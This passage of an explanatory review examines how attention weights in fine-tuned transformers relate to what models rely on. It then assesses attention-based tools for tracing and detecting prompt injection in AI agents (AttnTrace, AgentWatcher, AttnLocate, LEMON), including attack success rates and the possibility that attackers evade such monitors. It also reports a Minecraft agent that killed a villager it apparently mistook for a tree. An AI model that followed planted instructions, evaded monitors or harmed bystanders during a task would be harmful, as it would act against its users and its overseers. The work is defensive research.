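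A new input layer also complicates any comparison with GPT-2 before fine-tuning. Robot states, such as the household policy's object vectors, need this layer, and it starts out random. The attention at the start of training is therefore GPT-2's response to noise, which may differ from its response to text. This would matter a great deal for a head that attends to goal objects, but it hardly matters for the Markov heads, because their pattern persists with random inputs.

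### Choosing left or right

*Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024) avoided this problem by giving GPT-2 a decision task in words. The task is adapted from a neuroscience experiment in which an animal watches moving coloured dots and judges either their motion or their colour, depending on a cue. Lin turned each trial into a short text that gives the cue (motion or colour), then four numbers for the strength of leftward motion, rightward motion, green and red, and finally the choice. If the cue is motion, the correct choice is the side with the larger motion number. If the cue is colour, the correct choice is left when the green number is larger and right when the red number is larger.

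The two numbers for motion depend on a single random value c:

left = (1 − c) / 2 and right = (1 + c) / 2

With c = 0.4, the text gives 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right. A second random value sets the colour numbers the same way, so the two kinds of evidence often point to different sides and the policy has to use the cue.

Lin fine-tuned GPT-2 on 8,000 of these texts and trained an identical network from random parameters on 200,000. Lin then switched off one attention head at a time by setting its weights to zero and measured accuracy on new texts. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, accuracy dropped most without certain heads in the middle and later layers, such as head 3 in layers 8 and 9 and head 8 in layer 11. In the network trained from scratch, only heads in the first layer made a drastic difference, and these attended to the numbers in the text.

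The heads that matter in the fine-tuned network had attention that looked generic when averaged over many texts, although one would expect it to show some sign of the task. Lin concludes that these heads got their function mostly from pre-training and that GPT-2 reuses it for the new task.

If this is right, searching attention plots for heads that seem to fit the task would miss the heads that the fine-tuned network's accuracy depends on. The readable pattern appeared in the network without pre-training, but people usually want to explain pre-trained networks.

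However, the average could hide a task-specific pattern. Suppose a head gives the motion numbers a total weight of 0.6 and the colour numbers 0.1 when the cue is motion, and the reverse when the cue is colour. Its attention depends on the cue, but averaged over as many motion texts as colour texts, each pair of numbers gets 0.35, as if the cue made no difference. Separate averages for the two cues would show whether a head has this pattern.

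Lin's evidence that the generic pattern comes from pre-training is also indirect. The heads with the same numbers in the network trained from scratch didn't have the pattern, but this is weak evidence, because head 3 in layer 8 of one network has no special connection to head 3 in layer 8 of another that started from different random parameters. Plotting the same heads in GPT-2 before fine-tuning would be much better evidence, and it would be easy here because the task is in plain text.

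The two networks had different learning rates, batch sizes and ranges for c, as well as different starting points. The study also has the usual drawbacks of zero ablation. Lin acknowledges that it covers one task and that many of its findings rest on looking at plots. However, the basic contrast between early and late heads recurred in networks trained with other settings.

### Whether the attention that changes is the attention that matters

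Ranking heads by how much fine-tuning changed their attention would identify the heads that do the new task if fine-tuning changed only those heads. In an early comparison of this type, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on seven language tasks and calculated the cosine similarity between each head's attention weights before and after. On six of the seven tasks, the last two layers changed most. Because fine-tuning also greatly improved the scores, Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that these two layers hold the task-specific features.

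Kovaleva and colleagues also found that the vertical stripes in BERT's attention plots came almost entirely from the special tokens at the start and end of passages. Fine-tuning made some heads attend more to nouns, direct objects or negations, but those weights remained negligible compared with the stripes. Replacing a head's learned attention with equal weights for every token sometimes improved performance, by up to 1.2 points for a single head. Doing this to the entire first layer improved one task by 3.2 points. So a fine-tuned model can keep attention patterns that don't help with its task or even hurt its performance.

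A change in attention is easier to interpret if we know its direction. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined a language model that had learned to judge whether a document answers a search query. It tracked particular kinds of attention in every head, rather than one number for the total change. Attention between the query and the document rose throughout layers 8 to 22, while attention between matching words mostly fell from layer 11 onwards. In the household policy, one could track attention from the goal to the visible objects. A rise would suggest that fine-tuning had taught the policy to connect the two, but it wouldn't show that the policy's actions depend on that attention.

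Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether change and importance go together. (This is a different Li from the first author of the household paper.) They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-2 small, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each. They measured the change in a row of attention weights by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

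KL = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

where pⱼ is the weight on token j before fine-tuning and qⱼ the weight afterwards. The result is 0 if nothing changed. They averaged it over all rows, test inputs and heads to get one number per layer.

This measure treats gains and losses in attention differently. Suppose a row has two tokens, "milk" and an attention sink. If fine-tuning raises the weight on "milk" from 0.01 to 0.30, the divergence is 0.31. If it lowers the weight from 0.30 to 0.01, the divergence is 0.78. A head that learned to attend to "milk" would therefore rank below one that stopped doing so.

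Li, Sen and colleagues measured importance with a form of attribution patching that scores the connections between a model's components. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up the scores in each layer. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the highest total. Importance was concentrated in fewer layers than the changes in attention were. They describe the relationship between importance and attention change as weak in all four models.

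This undermines the inference that Kovaleva and colleagues drew from the last two layers of BERT. It also means that a large change in attention is not a reliable sign that a layer matters, and that a layer can matter a great deal even if its attention barely changes, as with the Markov heads.

The result has two limitations. First, the scores show which components the fine-tuned model uses, not which ones produced its gains from fine-tuning. A head that was already useful in the original GPT-2 will score high without having changed if the new task also needs it, so some mismatch between scores and changes is expected. Second, the comparison is between layers, and averaging over 12 heads can hide one that both changed and mattered.

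The selection of important components is also fairly broad. In GPT-2 small, the 400 selected connections involve 80 to 109 of the 144 heads, depending on the dataset. Corrupting these connections reduced performance on restaurant and other business reviews by 85%, but corrupting 400 random connections reduced it by 61%.

The breadth of the selection also affects the paper's finding about induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, a pattern that language models learn in pre-training. Li, Sen and colleagues report that, for GPT-2 small, induction heads overlap most with the important heads on a conversational question-answering dataset, at 16.7%. This percentage is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, and it corresponds to 19 of the 24 induction heads. However, 109 of the 144 heads counted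 as important, so a random choice of 24 would include about 18 of them. On film-review sentences, only 2 of the 24 induction heads counted as important, where chance would give about 13. The fine-tuned GPT-2 seems to rely little on this pre-trained pattern for sentiment, and the figures don't show that it relies on the pattern disproportionately for answering questions.

One could test what fine-tuning contributed to a particular head by putting the head's pre-trained parameters back into the fine-tuned policy. If the household policy acted the same after the query and key parameters of layer 11, head 4 were restored, then fine-tuning's changes to them were unnecessary, but if it stopped choosing the right object, they were needed. The head would still receive vectors from fine-tuned layers, so this test isolates only the effect of changes to the head's own parameters.

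### How far attention has to change with mean pooling

The household policy's mean pooling affects how much its attention has to change. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. One predicted from the first token's final vector, and the other used mean pooling.

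They measured how widely the first token spreads its attention with the entropy

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ

which is 0 if all the weight is on one token and about 3 if it is spread evenly over 20. When the prediction came from the first token, its entropy rose sharply in the last three layers. With mean pooling it changed little, and in the last layer it even fell slightly. A second measure, which compares the weights themselves before and after fine-tuning, gave the same picture.

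Mosbach and colleagues' explanation is that a model that predicts from a single token has to gather information about the whole sentence into that token, which only attention can do. An average over all tokens already includes information from each one, which is also why the toy policy with mean pooling still chose the milk without its attention head.

So we should expect fine-tuning to change attention less in the household policy than in one that acts on its last token. The policy could have learned a lot even if layer 11, head 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as in the original GPT-2, because the learning could be in the feed-forward layers, the vectors that heads copy or the action layer.

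Mean pooling only removes the need to gather information in one place. The policy still has to work out which visible objects the goal refers to, and averaging can't do that by itself. Some heads probably have to connect the goal with the room, whether they learned to do so in fine-tuning or in pre-training. The policy with GPT-2's weights frozen could use only the attention learned in pre-training, and it did much worse on novel tasks. But freezing also fixed the feed-forward layers, so attention may account for only part of the gap.

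Mosbach and colleagues measured only the attention of the first token, a token that has no special role under mean pooling. Other tokens' attention may have changed more. In GPT-2 the same measurement would be useless, because the first token can attend only to itself, so the entropy of its attention is always 0. For the household policy, one would have to compare the attention of the goal and history tokens instead.

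## Using attention to check what agents do

People use attention to check agents in three ways. The first is to find hypotheses, which only requires weights that help people come up with ideas to test in experiments. The second is to trace an action to the email or web page that caused it, which requires weights that rank texts roughly by their effect on the action. The third is to predict failures, which requires weights that differ between good and bad actions, whatever the cause.

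### Hypotheses about a Minecraft agent

VPT is an agent that plays Minecraft from screen images. It first learned to imitate people from 70,000 hours of video, then practised making a diamond pickaxe for over 230,000 hours of game time. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) plotted the attention weights of VPT's 64 heads.

VPT can attend only to the last 128 frames, or about six seconds, but it needs three to ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. To see how it keeps track of the task, Jucys and colleagues plotted the largest weight that any head gave to each earlier frame. The latest three or four frames always got large weights, and so did a few older key frames, such as the one where a block of dirt broke or a message announced a new stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggest that VPT uses the key frames to recognise which stage of the task it has reached,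 but they call this speculative.

The plot is weak evidence that VPT relies on the key frames, because one attention head out of 64 is enough to make a frame stand out. Hiding only those frames would test this, but the paper doesn't report that experiment. It does report erasing VPT's whole memory at every step, after which VPT barely managed to chop a single log. So VPT relies on its memory, but we don't know which frames it needs.

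They tested some other patterns more directly. One head attends to every fourth frame, and it kept this pattern when they showed VPT the same still image 1,000 times. This suggests that the head isn't following VPT's arm, even though the arm also repeats its swing every four frames.

They also replayed a recorded episode while zeroing, one at a time, each of the 8,192 numbers that the heads output. This changed the probability of attacking only at moments when VPT's choice of action was uncertain. In the frame they show for the first layer, the largest effects came from a head that nearly always attends to the previous frame. According to an earlier study they cite, removing this head doesn't make VPT worse at its task.

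Their most worrying finding came from an experiment rather than from attention plots. They placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and stopped him from moving, to test whether VPT relied on superficial cues, as image models often do. In about 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking him for a tree trunk. When they blocked attacks with a probability below 99%, VPT left the villager alone but got stuck trying to dig through grass.

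Jucys and colleagues studied a single trained copy of VPT, and they note that another training run might produce an agent that behaves differently. This limits how far the results generalise, but it matters less for generating hypotheses, since researchers can test them on other agents.

### Tracing an action to a passage

An agent that reads emails and web pages may find instructions that an outsider planted there and follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. After a suspicious action, an investigator wants to know which passage the agent was following.

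The simplest attention method scores each passage by the average weight that its tokens receive from the tokens of the agent's output, over all heads and layers. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, describe two problems with this average. (This is a different Wang from the first author of the study on how GPT-2 picks a name.)

One problem is noise, because most tokens in an important passage get little attention and the weight concentrates on a few, often full stops. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five largest token weights in each passage. Wang and colleagues also call these high-attention tokens sinks, and suspect that the model uses them to collect information about the surrounding sentence. Unlike GPT-2's sink at the first position, these tokens are spread through the text.

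The other problem is that passages giving the same instruction compete for attention, which lowers the weight each one gets. Suppose there are five such passages and, in one head, the main token of each has a score whose exponential is 10, while the exponentials of all other tokens add up to 10. Each main token then gets a weight of 10/60, or 0.17, whereas with only one such passage it would get 10/20, or 0.50. AttnTrace limits this competition by computing the scores on a random 40% of the passages, repeating this 30 times and averaging the results.

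If a draw keeps two of the five passages and 40% of everything else, each main token's weight rises to 10/24, or 0.42. But the softmax raises all the remaining weights in that head by the same factor of 2.5, so this alone can't improve the ranking within a head. Drawing subsets probably helps because AttnTrace averages over heads. In a head that gives 90% of its weight to the first token, which stays in every draw, the other weights rise by only about 6%, so the heads that attend to the passages contribute more to the average.

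To test the method, they planted an instruction five times in texts of about 11,000 words, cut the texts into passages of 100 words and had each method name five passages. In a second test, 5 of 50 passages contained false information that supported a wrong answer. The table shows what share of the named passages were planted ones, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model:

| Method | Planted instructions | False information | Seconds per case (instructions) |
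|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.95 | 21.7 |
| Gradients | 0.06 | 0.33 | 8.8 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.27 | 192.1 |
| Show the model one passage at a time | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| TracLLM, a search over groups of passages | 0.94 | 0.80 | 403.7 |

Removing one passage at a time worked badly, as we would expect when four other passages give the same instruction. Showing the model each passage alone and measuring how likely the suspicious output became was almost as accurate as AttnTrace on planted instructions, and about five times as fast. The advantage of using attention is therefore small for planted instructions, though it was much larger for false information.

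### When the agent's weights are closed

Companies such as OpenAI don't release the attention weights of their best models. Wang and colleagues get around this by giving the context and the closed model's output to Llama-3.1-8B and using Llama's attention weights. They then remove the five passages that AttnTrace names and check whether the original model still follows the planted instruction, which here appears three times in the text:

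| Model that wrote the output | Planted passages found | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 77% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 51% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 88% | 59% | 3% |

The method works almost as well for other models' outputs as for Llama's own. The removal test is the most convincing part, because it measures an effect on the model that produced the output. But removal is sometimes less effective. In the test with false information, Llama-3.1-70B still gave the wrong answer 11% of the time after the named passages were removed, compared with 3% when nobody had planted anything.

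Llama's attention can locate the passage GPT-5 followed, though it can't show how GPT-5 processed the text. This works because both models have learned to follow instructions, and an output that obeys an instruction is easy to match with it. A stand-in like Llama might do worse on an action that depends on a peculiarity of the original model.

### Learning how much each head should count

Averaging over heads treats all of them as equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn a coefficient θ for each head:

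score of a passage = Σ θₕ × (attention from head h to the passage)

Suppose head 1 gives passage A a weight of 0.30 and passage B a weight of 0.05, while head 2 gives A 0.05 and B 0.50. A plain average ranks B first, with 0.275 to A's 0.175. A weighted sum with coefficients of 1 for head 1 and 0.1 for head 2 ranks A first, with 0.305 to B's 0.10.

To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples. For each example, they hid a random half of the tokens from the model, measured how likely the original output still was, and repeated this 32 times. They then chose the coefficients for which the total score of the visible tokens best predicted this likelihood. Training takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times, but scoring a new example takes less than half the time of one run.

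The tests of the method, called AT2, covered summaries, answers to questions, and conclusions that a model drew from its own written reasoning. Hiding the text AT2 ranked highest lowered the probability of the output more than hiding the text ranked highest by plain averaging or gradients. AT2 did about as well as methods that run many ablations for every new example. It worked even for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model for which plain averaging was a poor guide.

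A method trained to predict the effect of removing text comes close to measuring reliance as we defined it for the household policy. But a large coefficient doesn't prove that a head carries the information, because the head may just attend to the same passages as other heads that carry it.

The coefficients may also fail to transfer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got similar results whether they trained them on the task of interest or on general examples. In the AttnTrace tests, however, AT2 beat plain averaging on planted instructions (0.87 against 0.77) and did worse on false information (0.66 against 0.75).

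### From a passage to an alarm

We can know which text influenced an action without knowing whether the agent should have followed it. For example, if the user asks for a summary of an email, the email should influence the result. Two systems from 2026 therefore add a second step to evaluate the text.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) feeds the user's task, everything the agent has read and its next action to Llama-3.1-8B. It slides a 10-token window over the text and finds where the average attention from the action is highest. It keeps this window with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after, to avoid cutting an instruction in half, and repeats the search to get three extracts. A second language model checks the extracts, 630 tokens in total, against a list of rules about what counts as an injected instruction.

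They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of office-like tasks with two kinds of injection attack, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. They also varied what the second model gets to read:

| What the second model reads | Success of the two attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No second model | 22% and 22% | 73% |
| Everything the agent has read | 1% and 0% | 70% |
| Passages with the highest average attention | 0% and 0% | 72% |
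| AgentWatcher's extracts | 1% and 0% | 71% |

AgentWatcher did better than the five existing detectors it was compared with, the best of which still let through 5 to 8% of attacks. But the second model did just as well when it read everything, so attention added almost nothing to security on this test. Attention helped more on some long texts. In a code-completion test, one type of attack succeeded 10% of the time when the second model read everything and 3% when it read the extracts. On long government reports, the rate was 6% either way.

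Each check takes about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend checking only risky actions. On AgentDyn, a harder set of tasks, AgentWatcher stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its tasks when there was no attack. Wang and colleagues note that harmless instructions can be hard to tell from malicious ones.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, train a detector called AttnLocate to find the exact start and end of the instruction that an agent is following. It works in four steps:

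1. Average the attention weights over the heads of each layer, then over layers, with the most weight on layers about two thirds of the way up.
2. For each token of outside text, record the mean, maximum and spread of the attention it receives from the final action, along with a summary that the detector learns.
3. Pass these numbers through a small neural network that predicts whether an instruction guided the action and, if so, where it starts and ends.
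4. Look up who supplied that text and raise an alarm if the supplier has no authority to order the action.

Attention sinks caused many false alarms. Without a correction, AttnLocate flagged 41.7% of acceptable actions by one version of the Qwen3-8B model. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 5.6% by giving extra weight in training to errors on unimportant tokens that received at least ten times the average attention. The share of unauthorised actions that AttnLocate caught fell from 94.6% to 92.7%.

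AttnTrace and AgentWatcher treat sinks in the opposite way, using heavily attended tokens to find important text. The two approaches are compatible if some sinks gather information about an instruction while others attract attention regardless of the text. A full stop could be a good marker of an important sentence even if the vector copied from it is short, as it often was in BERT.

In tests with harmful instructions in tool descriptions and tool outputs, AttnLocate caught 93.4% of unauthorised actions and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the others. The predicted and true spans of the instructions had an average overlap of 0.743, measured as the number of tokens in both spans divided by the number in either. For a 20-token instruction, a prediction of the right length that starts three tokens late would score about the same.

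These figures come from a separate detector for each combination of agent and dataset. When Gao and colleagues trained a detector on Qwen3-8B and used it on Phi-4, the overlap was 0.658, compared with 0.858 for a detector trained on Phi-4 itself. AttnLocate also did worse on longer inputs. It caught 97.2% of unauthorised actions with up to 256 tokens of input but 85.7% with more than 2,048, and many agents read far more than that. AttnLocate also needs the acting model's own attention weights, so outside users can't apply it to a closed model.

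An attacker who knows that a monitor uses attention can try to evade it, so good results on existing tests don't guarantee that the monitor will catch such an attacker.

### One action, several sources

All these methods give one ranking for each action, but different parts of an action can have different sources. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why the agent cancelled a reservation, while an earlier message from the customer explains which one.

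Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,396 questions about such actions, and a method that takes the question into account, using gradients from small stand-in models instead of attention. Three stand-ins together picked the right source for 64.5% of the test questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large commercial models tested. When they kept the action the same and changed the question, the ranking changed to suit the new question.

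Even the better method was wrong about a third of the time, so tracing an ordinary action to its source seems harder than finding planted text. Finding the step where an agent went wrong was harder still. On a separate set of hand-made examples, their method picked the exact step only 15.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the best earlier method they list. They stress that their traces describe evidence in the visible record and don't establish what caused the action inside the model.

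### Attention and the choice of tool

Agents often act by calling a tool, such as a weather service, from a list in their instructions. Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, asks whether they call the wrong tool because they pay too little attention to the right one. He or she defines

margin = attention to the right tool − average attention to the other tools

where attention to a tool is the total weight on its description, averaged over heads and layers.

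The margin separated right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.893 on 300 tasks from a public test of tool use, with three small models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure looks worse than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This margin uses attention from the finished call. When the margin was measured just before the model wrote the call, the AUROC was 0.787.

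But even when the models failed, the right tool usually got more attention than any other. In a version of the test where they had to choose from a list of names, this happened in 80% of their 198 failures, compared with 21% expected by chance.

The two results can both be true. Suppose that when the model succeeds, the right tool gets 0.050 and the others average 0.020, and that when it fails, the right tool gets 0.030 and the others average 0.025. The right tool is ahead both times, but its margin drops from 0.030 to 0.005, which is enough to predict the failure. A plot of the failure alone would still show the thickest line ending at the right tool.

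Chen then added a constant to the attention scores of the right tool's description in every head and layer. Adding 8 corrected 90.9% of the failures and turned 2.7% of the successes into failures. In a separate set of synthetic tasks, raising the scores for a wrong tool's description made the models choose that tool instead, so attention can control the choice.

This is weaker evidence about why the models fail without the boost. Adding 8 to a score multiplies its exponential by almost 3,000, which is far beyond the small differences in the margin. The description also includes the tool's name, which the model may just copy. When Chen boosted the description without the name, the boost corrected only 43.9% of the failures and spoiled 38.7% of the successes.

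Chen concludes that the models find the right tool but fail at a late stage, when they turn this into a choice. Two results support this conclusion. Moving the right tool to the top of the list corrected only 18.2% of failures, while adding a suitable vector to the residual stream corrected as many as the attention boost did. But both successful interventions push the model towards an answer the experimenter already knows, and a strong enough push could correct an error wherever it began.

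### Attention against a hidden-state probe

The margin can't serve as an alarm, because computing it requires knowing the right tool. A probe doesn't have this problem once someone has trained it. It is a simple classifier that predicts failure from the model's residual stream, in this case from the final layer just before the choice. Chen compared the two by AUROC:

| Tasks | Attention margin | Probe |
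|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, first model | 0.922 | 0.97 |
| Synthetic, second model | 0.573 | 0.98 |
| Real, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.898 | 0.736 |
| Real, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.824 | 0.857 |

The probe was clearly better than the margin on synthetic tasks, but on real tasks the result depended on the model. The margin had an advantage in this comparison because it uses the right answer and the finished call, although the probe needs labelled examples for training.

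Chen also built a version that doesn't need the right answer. When the model is unsure, this version picks whichever of the model's top three tools gets the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9% on the forced choice between tool names. However, the same models already named the right tool 92.9% of the time when they wrote the call freely. In conversations with several steps, the method lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. Giving the model the method's choice as a hint raised accuracy on complete calls by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

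### A monitor for models it hasn't seen

A detector that relies on particular attention heads needs them to be identified again for each new model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. It measured how strongly each head attended to the source text for a made-up word, and found a correlation of only 0.04 between heads with the same layer and number in the two models.

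The monitor LEMON treats each token as a node in a graph and each attention weight as part of a link between two nodes. It processes the links with a neural network whose output doesn't change when the heads within a layer are reordered. LEMON can therefore learn that some combination of attention patterns signals trouble without learning which head numbers are involved. It also uses the probability the monitored model gave to each token it wrote.

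Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested LEMON on 16 models with 135 million to 13 billion parameters. On six of them, they trained it on five models at a time and tested it on the sixth, where it had to spot made-up content in answers, summaries and descriptions of data. They then tested it on ten other models answering questions from memory. The table gives the average AUROC for the version that did best:

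| Monitor | Six models | Ten further models |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities alone | 0.598 | 0.538 |
| Probe trained on other models | 0.514 | not reported |
| LEMON without attention | 0.645 | not reported |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 | not reported |
| Full LEMON | 0.694 | 0.677 |

The full monitor scored higher on average than every alternative, but with an AUROC of 0.694, it still ranks a made-up token and an ordinary one in the wrong order almost a third of the time. Attention and token probabilities contributed about equally. Models store information in their residual streams in different ways, so a probe trained on one can't be expected to work on another, and the probe's weak result doesn't show that attention is better in general.

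LEMON also did poorly on some models. On Phi-4-mini it scored 0.551 to 0.565, below the 0.597 for token probabilities alone. LEMON averaged 0.650 on a second task, predicting from a prompt whether a model would give in to a harmful request. The best alternative on that task, which measures attention to the instructions, averaged 0.585. On Mistral-Nemo, LEMON was barely better than chance, at 0.550 to 0.573.

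LEMON slows a model down by only 6 to 8%, so it could run all the time. But none of its six datasets involves an agent taking actions. For some models, another language model labeled the made-up content. How well LEMON would predict an agent's mistakes is unknown.

### Why an accurate detector may not explain anything

An attention pattern can help detect failures even if it doesn't cause them. Suppose that when the household policy can't find the object it needs, one of its heads attends by default to the first object in the list, which happens to be a lamp, but copies almost nothing from it. A monitor that watches this head could catch many mistakes, and the head's attention map would show a thick line to the lamp at each one. But the lamp plays no part in the mistakes, and removing the head wouldn't prevent any of them.

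AttnTrace uses the attention weights of a stand-in model, Llama-3.1-8B, to find the text that led to GPT-5's output. Those weights can't faithfully explain GPT-5's computation, because GPT-5 never computed them. They are still useful because they predict what happens when someone removes that text.

A detector's accuracy and an explanation's faithfulness also need different tests. We test a detector by comparing its alarms with known failures, preferably on new models and tasks. Testing an explanation based on an attention head requires an intervention such as activation patching. Chen ran both kinds of test and found that the margin predicts failures and that a large artificial boost in attention can correct them. Neither result shows that a low margin caused the original failures.

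### What to conclude from one alarm

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common bad actions are. If 100 out of 100,000 actions followed an unauthorised instruction, AttnLocate, at its average rates, would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 6,700 of the other 99,900. Only 1.4% of the alarms would be real. If one action in ten followed such an instruction, 61% of the alarms would be real. We can't judge a single alarm well from published test rates until we know how often such attacks occur in actual use.

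An alarm may also correctly identify a planted instruction but wrongly flag the agent's action. In Wang and colleagues' example of AgentWatcher's output, the agent is about to look up a date, which is harmless. The second model raises the alarm because the text contains a planted instruction to transfer money, but there is no sign that the agent is following it.

To find out whether a passage led to an action, an investigator can remove the passage and run the agent again from the same point. Agents often choose at random among likely actions, so one rerun isn't enough. If an agent forwards an invoice to a stranger in 18 of 20 runs with the passage and in 1 of 20 without it, the action almost certainly depends on that passage. Removing another passage of similar length is a useful comparison, because any change to the input might affect what the agent does.

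If the agent still forwards the invoice, the passage may be irrelevant, or another passage may contain the same instruction. Removing all the highest-ranked passages together can help distinguish these cases. These tests don't require access to the agent's attention weights, so they also work for closed models. They do require a copy of the agent's environment from before the action, which can be hard to recreate once the agent has sent an email or changed a file.
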